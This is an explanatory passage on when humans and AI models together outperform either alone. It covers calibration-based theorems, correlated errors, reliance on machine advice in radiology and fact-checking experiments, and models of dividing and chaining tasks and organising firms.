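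The tree is therefore mainly an option where a person has to approve every decision, since its final answer always has at least one person's support. Berger and colleagues suggest using it for breast-cancer screening, for which European guidelines recommend two independent radiologists. Moving the machine's cut-off can also make the tree more or less cautious. A positive result needs both people if the machine always answers "no cancer", but only one if it always answers "cancer".

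### No free lunch

Hiring a second person is expensive. An alternative is to use the first two judges' confidence, which the tree ignores, but no rule for doing so is safe in general. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proved this, and the result covers both following the more confident judge and averaging the two probabilities.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions scored by the share of correct answers. Two or more judges each give a probability, and each judge is calibrated, meaning that 75% of the claims it rates 75% likely to be valid are valid. A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call the rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the *worst* judge. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same judge, except possibly when another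 judge is completely certain, giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

In an invented example, a person and a machine each estimate the chance that a claim is valid, and the desk pays if the estimate is above 50%.

| Number of claims | Person's estimate | Machine's estimate | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 33% | 54% | Invalid |
| 6 | 75% | 100% | 88% | Valid |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 67% | Valid |
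| 2 | 33% | 75% | 54% | Invalid |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | 88% | Valid |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | 67% | Valid |

Both judges are calibrated. For example, the person gives eight claims a 75% chance of being valid, and six of them are. Each judge alone gets 15 of the 18 claims right. Averaging their probabilities gets only 14 right, and so does following the more confident judge, because both rules result in paying all four invalid claims.

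Yet the estimates contain enough information to get all 18 right. Whenever one judge says 75% and the other says 33%, the claim is invalid. A desk that had recorded both estimates alongside the outcomes would notice this pattern, but would not find it from either judge's calibration. A judge's 75% estimates are correct on average, but may be badly off for the claims that the other judge puts at 33%.

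The theorem rules out a guarantee of synergy, but averaging or voting can still produce it in a particular job. Peng and colleagues give two conditions that make this possible. One is independent errors, which explain why the tree does so well on paper. The other is data on how the judges' answers vary with each other and with the truth. They doubt that anyone can ensure independence between a person and a machine, so they recommend collecting the data. Their exception for certainty also allows one judge to make all the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes, though this is safe only if those are certain to be mistakes.

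The theorem depends on each of its assumptions. It covers fixed rules, but tossing a coin to choose between two judges is never worse than the worse judge, since it gives the mean of their accuracies. Scoring also matters, because if the result is a probability scored by squared error, the average of the two judges' probabilities is never worse than the worse judge's. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers.

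Campagner and colleagues offer their test as a way around the result. A person settling a disagreement may notice something about the case, such as a blurred scan, that the two probabilities leave out. That makes synergy possible, but the knee scans showed that people don't necessarily use such information well.

### Learning how the judges' errors are related

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues built a method that learns from joint human and machine data. They showed 145 people distorted pictures of animals and everyday objects and asked them to choose one of 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers judged the same 4,800 pictures and gave a probability for every category.

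Their model assumes that each judge has a hidden score for every category, which is higher on average for the right category, and that two judges' scores are correlated. It estimates the correlation and each judge's ability from pictures with known answers, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable category for each new picture. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

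In the model, two equally able judges together have a signal √(2/(1 + *ρ*)) times as strong as one judge's. Adding the second judge strengthens the signal by 20% at a correlation of 0.4, but by only 8% at 0.7. A machine that is less correlated with a person than a second person would be can therefore be the better partner, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

With those correlations and equally noisy scores, the formula predicts that a mixed pair will beat both two people and two machines only when the machine's signal is between roughly 79% and 127% as strong as the person's. Steyvers and colleagues also found a fairly narrow range in their data. Their "complementarity" means beating both kinds of unmixed pair, which is a different test from synergy.

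Confidence was useful once the model was trained to use it. On the least distorted pictures, human-machine pairs were right 89.5% of the time when the method used only their chosen categories. Adding both judges' confidence and a correction for typical mistakes raised this to 93.3%. On the most distorted pictures, the same additions raised accuracy from 63.6% to 74.8%. The machine's probabilities helped more than the person's three-level ratings, but asking people how sure they are takes little effort.

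A simpler Bayesian method, by Gavin Kerrigan and colleagues, needs only the machine's probabilities and a record of how often the person gives each answer when each answer is true. Suppose the machine gives a claim a 70% chance of being valid, and a person who is right 80% of the time on both valid and invalid claims says it is invalid. The combined chance that it is valid is

(0.7 × 0.2)/(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%,

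so the person's answer wins. If the machine had said 90%, the combined figure would be 69% and the machine would win.

This calculation assumes that the person's answer is unrelated to the machine's probability, both among valid claims and among invalid ones. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that this assumption becomes harder to maintain as the machine improves, because a very good model picks up the same features of a case that sway the person. The combined probabilities then become less trustworthy.

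*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) gives a medical example of how much the independence of two judgements can matter. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%, which could be enough to start treatment. But if the machine merely repeats what the doctor saw, the chance is still 6.5% after the second flag, and a doctor who treats the flags as independent would believe it was 83.1%.

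Amin and colleagues measure this overlap as the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. In their model, if the machine is as well informed as the person and half its evidence is new, its recommendation adds only a third as much precision as it would with no overlap. Seeing the recommendation never hurts someone who accounts for the overlap correctly, but someone who ignores it counts the shared evidence twice, and a weak machine can then make their decisions worse. When the overlap is large, the best choice switches from the person alone to the machine alone as the machine improves, and the pair is never best.

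All these methods need some idea of how good the machine is at the task in question, which is hard to get when models change every few months. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person could be sure of gaining from a machine while knowing only a minimum for how closely its estimates track the truth. They compare the result with the person alone, so the gain is augmentation. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, a cautious rule that gives the machine a small weight always helps. If they are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires

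shared error < minimum link between machine and truth × share of noise in the person's estimate,

where the first two quantities are covariances (correlations before rescaling). The more errors they share, the better the machine or the worse the person has to be.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation for GPT-5-era models in two datasets. It was 0.96 for forecasts of events in ForecastBench and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments. The first figure probably exaggerates the problem, because two forecasters who always answer 50% on yes-or-no questions have perfectly correlated errors, whatever else they know. The human forecasts in the ForecastBench sample also had a squared error of 0.514, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

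They tried to lower the correlation by changing the prompt, for example by asking the model to look for factors that people might have missed. Only one of the dozen or so combinations they tested made it negative. Asking for contrarian reasoning about the social-science experiments lowered it from 0.22 to −0.34, and combining the model's predictions with people's then cut the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human predictions alone. The model's predictions were more useful to combine with a person's even though they had become less accurate, with their squared error rising from 0.029 to 0.035.

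## How people use machine advice

A formula can combine human and machine judgements, but in most workplaces a person does it. A doctor or a claims handler sees the machine's answer, compares it with their own and makes the final decision. Much of the possible gain is lost here because people reject good advice and follow bad advice.

### Rescues and rejected corrections

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a machine 80%, with independent errors. When only the person is right, they stick to their answer 70% of the time. When only the machine is right, they accept its correction half the time. When the two agree, the person keeps that answer.

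| | Share of cases | Final answer is right in | Adds to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | all of them | 56.0 points |
| Only the person right | 14% | 70% of them | 9.8 points |
| Only the machine right | 24% | 50% of them | 12.0 points |
| Both wrong | 6% | none of them | 0 points |
| **Total** | 100% | | **77.8%** |

The person and machine together scored 7.8 points higher than the person alone but 2.2 points lower than the machine alone, so there was augmentation without synergy. Perfect use of the advice would have given 94%.

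Compared with the machine alone, the person makes two changes. They rescue 9.8% of cases by overruling wrong advice, and they spoil 12% by rejecting correct advice. The hybrid beats the machine only if the rescues outnumber the rejected corrections:

*kP* > (1 − *a*)*M*,

where *P* and *M* are the shares of cases that only the person and only the machine get right, *k* is how often the person keeps a correct answer against wrong advice, and *a* is how often they accept a useful correction. Here the person would have to accept more than 59% of the useful corrections, or keep more than 86% of their own correct answers.

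Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Telling people to trust the machine more reduces under-reliance but usually increases over-reliance. A person who follows the machine in a fixed share of disagreements, chosen at random, can't on average be more accurate than the better of the two. The person in the table follows 50% of the right advice and only 30% of the wrong advice, so they can partly tell good advice from bad, but not well enough for synergy.

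If those two habits stay the same while the machine changes, the hybrid's accuracy is 49% plus 0.36 times the machine's. The hybrid then beats both the person and the machine only if the machine is between about 58% and 77% accurate. Replacing the 80% machine with a 90% one raises the hybrid's accuracy by only 3.6 points, to 81.4%.

A better machine also gives people less reason to check it. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the operations researcher Gérard Cachon points out that motivating careful inspection gets more expensive as errors become rarer. Suppose each check costs a worker $2 of effort and always finds an error if there is one. A bonus for each error found would have to be at least $20 if the machine is wrong 10% of the time, and $200 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Companies that don't pay for vigilance may "quietly lose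 it", according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

### Radiologists with a good assistant

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) reports an experiment on how professionals use advice that is usually better than their own judgement. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, estimated the probability of various abnormalities and recommended whether to follow up. They worked with and without the machine's estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

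The machine was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that used only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its estimates slowed them down by 4% and didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which CheXpert didn't have, did reduce their average error by 4%.

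They did use the machine's advice, which reduced the average gap between their estimates and the machine's by 18%. The advice brought no benefit on average because it helped when the machine gave an abnormality a very low probability but did harm when the machine's prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes, one of which was under-reliance. An ideal reasoner would give the machine's evidence and their own a weight of 1 each, but the radiologists gave the machine's about 0.26 and their own 0.88. Under-reliance can't explain the harm, though, because someone who adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but too little, changes their decision only when the evidence justifies it.

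The other mistake was to treat the machine's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 60% chance of disease, and then the machine estimates 30%. If the two estimates were independent, the machine's 30%, which is three times the usual rate, would raise the combined estimate to 85%. But if the machine usually gives a much higher figure for a shadow like this one, its 30% is a reason to go below 60%.

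The researchers estimate that treating the two as independent led the radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, the advice increased their average error by about 4 percentage points.

The researchers then used the machine's estimate for each X-ray to calculate whether the machine, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the machine's advice should handle it. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best policy involved a radiologist in about half of cases if a missed diagnosis was judged serious enough. In most of those cases, the radiologist did better without seeing the advice.

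CheXpert is an old system. A current one could also read the clinical history and explain its answer, and the explanation might change how radiologists use it. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to generative AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is treating advice as a second opinion when it rests on evidence one already has. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models when this does harm. In *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, Zewe (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes a wrong diagnosis as confirmed because the AI agrees with it.

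The model covers yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely at the start. The evidence consists of clues that are equally informative and independent of each other once the answer is known. The person and the machine each have some of the clues. The overlap is again the share of the machine's clues that the person already has.

Two numbers describe the person's behaviour. Awareness is how far they allow for the overlap, from 0 (they ignore it completely) to 1. Trust is the weight they give the machine's evidence, where 1 means they don't discount it. The person adds up the weighted evidence and chooses the answer it supports.

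Suppose someone with ten clues is right 80% of the time, has a trust of 1 and ignores the overlap between their clues and the machine's. If the machine has one of those ten clues, the person counts it twice and their accuracy falls to 79.2%. A better machine, with three of the ten, lowers it to 78.6%. If the machine has all ten, the person counts every clue twice, so the clues' relative weights are correct again and accuracy returns to 80%.

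The losses in this example are small but close to the worst the model allows. With a trust of 1, its formulas imply that double-counting can lower someone's accuracy by at most about 1.4 points compared with having no advice. People who trust the machine too much can lose more. Double-counting also wastes some of the gain from any new evidence the machine has.

Kong and colleagues work out which policy is most accurate when the person completely neglects the overlap. The last two columns give the machine's total evidence as a percentage of the person's.

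| Trust | Overlap | Hybrid beats the person once the machine has | Machine alone beats the hybrid once it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | any evidence | 162% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 107% |
| 0.5 | 50% | any evidence | 141% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | somewhat over 100% |

When the person and the machine know mostly the same things, there is only a narrow range in which the hybrid beats both. Lower trust protects people from a weak machine that repeats what they know, but it also lets a strong machine overtake the hybrid sooner. Using an earlier version of the model, Amin and colleagues concluded that the machine alone eventually outperforms the hybrid if machines keep improving and people don't get better at using them.

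Kong and colleagues tested the model by reanalysing data from ChatBench, a 2025 experiment with online workers. The workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's response and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people, who had help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

The advice raised people's accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. With GPT-4o, people using its advice scored 85.1%, but the model alone scored 88.4%, so people rejected correct advice more often than they correctly overruled wrong advice, by about three questions in every hundred. With Llama, people using its advice scored 79.5% and the model alone scored 78.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

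The workers' main problem was that they relied too little on the machine's advice. Kong and colleagues estimated the workers' trust at 0.285 and found that the data didn't fit complete correlation neglect. The overlap was also low, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. With trust at 0.285, even complete neglect would make advice harmful only if the overlap were above about 86%. The study therefore couldn't test the model's prediction that a better machine can make people's decisions worse.

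The trust estimate may also make the workers look more stubborn than they were. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by its success rate on each question over up to 50 attempts. But the workers saw only one response, so they may have discounted good advice because they couldn't tell how reliable it was.

Kong and colleagues propose adjusting trust to the level that gives the best accuracy, which may be below 1 when the machine is weak and repetitive. They simulated a rule that settled disagreements using each worker's confidence and the AI's record. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, while the workers followed it in 70%. The rule raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o's own score. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning and see when it was bad.

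Their other main remedy is to reduce the overlap by training AI to supply what people lack, even if that doesn't make the AI more accurate. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, similarly suggests in the discussion reported by Wharton Human AI Research that a slightly weaker machine with independent information may make a better partner. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he also suggests training people to combine several pieces of evidence, though he calls this hard.

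Finally, according to the model, an employer should withhold the machine's advice if the machine is too weak to help, show it when the human and machine together do better than either alone, and automate the task once the machine does better by itself.

### Choosing which cases need a person

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026; first released in 2025) tested a case-by-case version of that rule on people. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and were paid for accuracy. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated those estimates.

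In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw this probability for every statement. They did better than the machine only when the probability was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, where the machine could only guess, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, where the machine was more confident, they would have done better by following its prediction.

The researchers used these results to predict how other arrangements would perform, assuming that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. They then tried five arrangements on a new group, and every prediction was within about two percentage points of the result.

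| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without advice | 68.9% |
| People, with the machine's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of only three probability levels | 72.5% |
| Machine when confident, otherwise people without advice | 74.7% |
| Machine when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The machine alone would have scored about 73.3%. Showing people its advice on every statement therefore gave augmentation without synergy, while letting it decide the cases where its confidence was high gave synergy. The second approach also reduced the human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20, averaged over all statements. Showing people its probability for the remaining cases added 0.2 points, which could be chance. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the machine.

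If a person has to make every decision, the machine's advice is still worth showing, since it raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Showing the advice in three levels, like a traffic light, worked as well as showing exact probabilities.

The participants under-relied on the machine for a different reason from the radiologists. They gave its probability roughly the right weight, but were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves. They were wrong about 16% of the statements they rated as certainly true and 29% of those they rated as certainly false. Assuring such people that the machine is reliable would not address their overconfidence.

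Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the machine's assessment was certain than when it was at 50%, although Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this had only a small effect on accuracy.

GPT-4o was a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024. A later repeat of the calculation used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement still sent some statements to people, but far fewer than with GPT-4o, and it was negligibly more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

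### Who gets more out of the machine

These averages don't show how widely people differ. Almost half of the radiologists (48%) became more accurate with advice, even though the group as a whole did not. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) looks at what successful users have in common.

Ming's pilot study recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, to forecast real events listed on Polymarket, a betting market. They worked in teams of three, some with access to one of four AI models, but each person entered their own forecasts. Ming scored the forecasts by the squared error of their probabilities, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 25. She later sorted the participants with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

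| Forecasters | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Worked interactively with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, each alone | – | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B alone | – | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | – | 7.1 |
| Polymarket's own odds | – | 3.5 |

The nine people who worked interactively with the AI had a lower average error than each of the four models. They tended to explore what might upset a forecast or what the market might be missing, and left the parts that depended on data to the AI. The nine who used the AI to check an earlier guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, hardly better than people without it and far worse than any of the models.

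But the evidence for synergy is weak. The comparison between the interactive users and the four models pooled gave *p* = .06, just above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. Ming writes that these users matched or exceeded the market, but their average error was slightly higher than the market's. The nine people could also have come from as few as three teams, and teammates who discuss a question don't produce independent forecasts.

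Sorting people afterwards by how they used the AI creates another problem, because their use of it may reflect how good they already were at forecasting. The groups are also hard to interpret, because people who copied the AI's answers should have had about the same error as the AI, but the group that mostly adopted them had nearly twice the models' average error.

Among people with AI, those who were better at seeing things from another person's perspective made more accurate forecasts (a correlation of −0.32 with error, *p* = .04). Curiosity and intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong, were also linked to greater accuracy, but these links could have been due to chance. Scores on reasoning tests predicted accuracy among people working without AI, but not among people working with it.

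The nine interactive users scored much higher than the other AI users on all three personal traits. But they also scored higher on the reasoning tests, so ability may have helped them. Ming describes the findings as preliminary and is preparing a larger study, in which she plans to assign people to ways of working where possible.

A separate group of 30 people used a small model that asked questions and withheld direct answers. Of these, 30% worked with it interactively, compared with 21% in the main study, and these interactive users had an average error of 4.2. Those who would otherwise have copied the model's answers had an error of 14.9, no better than people without AI. Users rated the model at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

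## Dividing a job by skill and by step

A person and a machine can also share a job by each doing a different part of every case. In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiment, by contrast, the best arrangements gave each statement entirely to one or the other.

Suppose a job consists of a decision and its execution, and succeeds only if both go well. The person gets 95% of decisions right but executes only 70% of them properly. The machine gets 70% of decisions right and executes 95% of them properly. Working alone, each completes 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of jobs. If the person decides and the machine executes, they complete 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. An evaluator who scored only finished jobs would rate the two as equals and miss the gain from dividing the work.

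The 90.25% assumes that nothing goes wrong in between. If the handoff succeeds with probability *t*, the pair completes 0.9025*t* of the jobs, which is above 66.5% only if *t* is more than about 74%. In general, *t* has to be higher than both of these ratios:

machine's success at deciding / person's success at deciding

person's success at executing / machine's success at executing

When the two workers differ less, the handoff has to be more reliable. If each worker's weaker score were 90% instead of 70%, the handoff would have to succeed about 95% of the time.

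Dividing the job also avoids paying for both the person and the machine to do all of it. Suppose deciding takes half of the person's usual $12 and executing takes half of the machine's $1. The divided job then costs $6.50 instead of $13. That is $5.50 more than the machine alone, but there are about 24 fewer failures per hundred jobs, so dividing the job is worth it if a failure costs more than about $23.

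The person may also get better at deciding once a machine does the executing. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the rest. Suppose a person does three tasks at 80% quality each, for an overall quality of 51%. If a machine does one of them at 75% and the extra time lifts the other two to 90%, overall quality rises to 61%, even though the machine is worse than the person at its task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that judging tasks one at a time is misleading, because automating one changes the return to automating the others.

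### Merging two workers' skills

*A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) extends the idea to jobs made up of multiple tasks, each of which needs several skills. The framework divides every skill into a decision-level part, such as working out why a program crashes, and an action-level part, such as writing the fix. Each part has a difficulty *s* between 0 and 1.

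A worker, human or AI, has one ability profile for decisions and another for actions. Each profile gives the worker's average ability at each difficulty, plus some random variation. In the simplest version, average ability at difficulty *s* is 1 − (1 − *a*)*s*, so every worker is perfect at the easiest parts (*s* = 0) and has ability *a* at the hardest (*s* = 1).

The error rate on each part is 1 minus the ability shown on that part. In the main examples, the job's error rate is the average of the parts' error rates, and the job succeeds if that average is at or below a threshold. Strength in one part can therefore make up for weakness in another, which was impossible in the two-part example above.

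Near the threshold, a small improvement in a worker's ability can greatly raise the chance of success. In a job with many skills, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so the error rate lands close to its expected value. A worker whose expected error rate is just above the threshold therefore nearly always fails, and one just below it nearly always succeeds. In a simulated job with 20 skills and 20 tasks, raising *a* for decisions from 0.492 to 0.513 raised the chance of success from 20% to 80%. The change is sharper when workers are more consistent and when the job has more skills.

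Celis and colleagues use this jump in a theorem about merging workers. The merged worker combines worker 1's better decisions with worker 2's actions. If replacing worker 2's decisions with worker 1's moves the expected error rate from clearly above the threshold to clearly below it, the merged worker's chance of success is at least 1 − 2*θ* higher than worker 2's. Here, "clearly" means that the chance of a lucky success above the threshold, or an unlucky failure below it, is at most *θ*. With *θ* at 5%, the gain is at least 90 percentage points. A similar condition on the action abilities guarantees a gain over worker 1.

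A smaller difference can still have a large effect, as in this simulated example:

| Who does the job | Decision ability | Action ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Worker 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Worker 1 decides, worker 2 acts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |

The formula implies that merging the two workers lowers the average error rate by only about 9%, from roughly 25% to 23%, but this is enough to get it under the threshold of 25%. Merging would have achieved nothing if both workers had been far below the required standard, and would have been unnecessary if both had been far above it. An employer also has to know who is better at what, because swapping the roles would pair the two abilities of 0.4, and that combination would almost always fail.

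Celis and colleagues use the same theorem to explain why AI assistance often helps weaker workers most. If two people decide equally well and the machine executes for both, how well each could execute alone no longer matters.

### What the test on programmers can show

To try the framework on real data, the researchers used the job of computer programmer, for which O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 18 skills and 17 tasks. They took ability scores for people and for PaLM, an early Google language model, from BIG-bench Lite, a collection of 24 tests. Neither source separates deciding from acting, so they asked GPT-4o to estimate how much of each skill is decision-making. GPT-4o also judged which skills each task needs.

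The jump in success remained but became more gradual when a worker's skills rose and fell together, for example because of tiredness. Going from a 20% to an 80% chance of success took an increase of 0.27 in decision ability when the parts varied independently, and 0.44 when each part had a 40% chance of following the worker's general state that day.

They then simulated merging a person with a machine. In the best region, the merged worker always succeeded, while neither the person nor the machine alone succeeded more than 60% of the time. That region was narrow, since the machine's action ability had to be between 0.78 and 0.82.

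The machine in this simulation was also hypothetical. In the profiles fitted to BIG-bench Lite, the person is better on average than PaLM at every difficulty, and each worker has the same profile for decisions as for actions, so the person should do both parts. The gain appeared only after the researchers replaced PaLM with a machine whose ability to carry out actions doesn't fall as the work gets harder.

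The exercise therefore shows that the framework can use real job descriptions and that the jump doesn't depend on perfectly independent skills. It isn't evidence that programmers and AI complement each other, because neither wrote any code for it. Celis and colleagues also leave out time and cost, and they assume that the merged worker loses nothing in the handoff.

### Why neighbouring steps go together

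Work is often a sequence of steps. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gives an example in which an AI agent got stuck navigating the files. When a person handled that step, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet and completed the analysis 68.7% faster than the person alone. This is only one task, but it supports giving each step to whoever is better suited to it.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show when that advice is wrong. In their model, a person can do a step by hand or have AI attempt it and check the result. If one attempt takes *c* of the person's time to prompt and check, and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected cost of trying until it works is *c*/*q*. AI can also do several steps in a row while the person checks only the last result. Such a chain costs

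*c* for the last step / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

A longer chain is more likely to fail somewhere, but it needs only one check per attempt. In their example, the costs are in units of the person's time:

| Step | Done by hand | One AI attempt, with check | AI's success rate | AI until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

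If each step goes to whichever is cheaper, the person does the first two and the AI does the third, at a total cost of 35.4. Giving all three to the AI as one chain costs 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6, even though the AI is much worse value than the person on step 2. Returning step 2 to the person would break the chain, so someone would have to do step 1 by hand or check it separately, at a cost of about 25.

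The result depends heavily on the final check. That check costs 4 but has to reveal any mistake in step 1, which would cost 25 to check by itself. This could be realistic if a mistake in the data makes the final report obviously absurd, but not if it shifts a figure by 5%. If each final check cost more than about 9, the chain would cost more than the step-by-step arrangement, which costs 35.4. Demirer and colleagues accept that longer chains may take longer to check, but argue that adding a step is still worthwhile if the extra checking costs less than handling that step separately.

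They also assume that attempts are independent. The chain in the example needs about four attempts on average, and would need more if failures tended to repeat, as GLM 5.2's did on GDPval.

The order of the steps matters too, so an employer can't compare two jobs just by counting the steps AI can do. Suppose a job has two steps that AI does fairly well (each costs 8 by hand or 6 per AI attempt, with a 70% success rate) and two that it does badly (each costs 6 by hand or 3.5 per attempt, with a 30% success rate). If good and bad steps alternate, the cheapest plan is to do all four by hand, for a total of 28. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain for 12.2 instead of the 16 they cost by hand, and the total falls to 24.2.

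Chains also mean that improvements in AI can lower the total cost unevenly. In another example, one step succeeds with probability *α*, the quality of the AI, and a harder step before it succeeds with probability *α*¹¹. Raising *α* from 0.5 to about 0.92 lowers the total cost from 14 to 10.3, with the person still doing the harder step by hand. Above 0.92, chaining the two steps gives a lower total cost than doing the harder step by hand, and the total falls to 4 as *α* reaches 1.

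### Do people use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in records of which tasks people use Anthropic's Claude for, matched to the tasks in O\*NET. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini order them for each occupation. They also used 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, that practitioners had written down in sequence.

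In both sources, tasks done with AI came in longer runs than they would have by chance. The runs were still short, averaging 1.45 tasks in O\*NET and 1.16 steps in the business processes.

A task was also more likely to be done with AI if the one next to it was. Each neighbour done with AI was associated with an increase of about 11 percentage points, or 4 to 6 points after adjusting for the type of occupation or activity. Even the smaller increase is substantial, because people do only 13% of O\*NET tasks with AI. Tasks two places away made no clear difference after the same adjustments.

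Among business processes with the same share of steps suitable for AI, those where the suitable steps were more scattered used AI less. But the O\*NET data showed no clear effect, possibly because the order of the tasks was an estimate.

Demirer and colleagues describe these results as associations and don't claim that automating one task causes its neighbour to be automated. The data record a task as done with AI whether or not the person was closely involved, so they can't show whether anyone skipped the checks between steps, which is the central part of the mechanism. Two neighbouring tasks may both suit AI for the same reason, even if a person reviews each one.

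### What a handoff does to job design

Chaining reduces the number of times work passes between person and machine. Handoffs between people also limit how narrowly an employer can divide a job. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage rises with the total skill the job needs, and that the employer pays this wage for every hour, including hours that need little skill, such as when a professor wipes the board. This favours narrow jobs, but each handoff between workers takes time.

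In one example, three tasks need skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Handing over the work takes 3 units of time after the first task and 0.5 units after the second. The cost of a job is its total skill multiplied by its total time, including any handoff time.

| How the tasks are divided | Cost if handoffs are free | Cost with handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Three jobs: 1, 2 and 3 | **9** | 18.5 |
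| Two jobs: 1–2 and 3 | 16 | **18** |
| Two jobs: 1 and 2–3 | 15 | 24 |
| One job: 1–3 | 30 | 30 |

If handoffs took no time, three specialists would be by far the cheapest design. With the real handoffs, the lowest cost doubles, and combining the first two tasks into one job becomes slightly cheaper because it avoids the slow handoff between them. If that handoff took 2.8 units instead of 3, three separate jobs would be cheapest again.

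AI can change the best design even if handoffs stay as slow as before. Suppose it takes over the first task and leaves a person to check the result, and checking takes as long as the task did but needs a skill of only 1. The three-job design now costs 10.5, less than the 11 for the two-job design, because the slow handoff uses up a cheaper worker's time. If AI had also shortened the task, that would have favoured combining jobs. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower.

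### Human firms, machine firms and mixed firms

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines which combinations of human and AI workers survive when firms compete. In its model, each worker, human or AI, has task skills and a separate ability to coordinate. The ability to coordinate determines how well output per worker holds up as a firm grows.

In the main example, a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills, which penalises any weak area. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. A machine that scored 4 on both skills would have a competence of 4, which is higher than that of any of these workers alone but lower than the team's. A hybrid may therefore have to compete with a well-chosen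 group of people, as well as with the machine alone and one person alone.

The model gives conditions that are sufficient for each type of firm, provided that firms can reach their best size:

| Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|
| All firms are machine-only | A machine costs no more than the lowest wage people would accept, and it beats every possible mix of people on every skill and on coordination |
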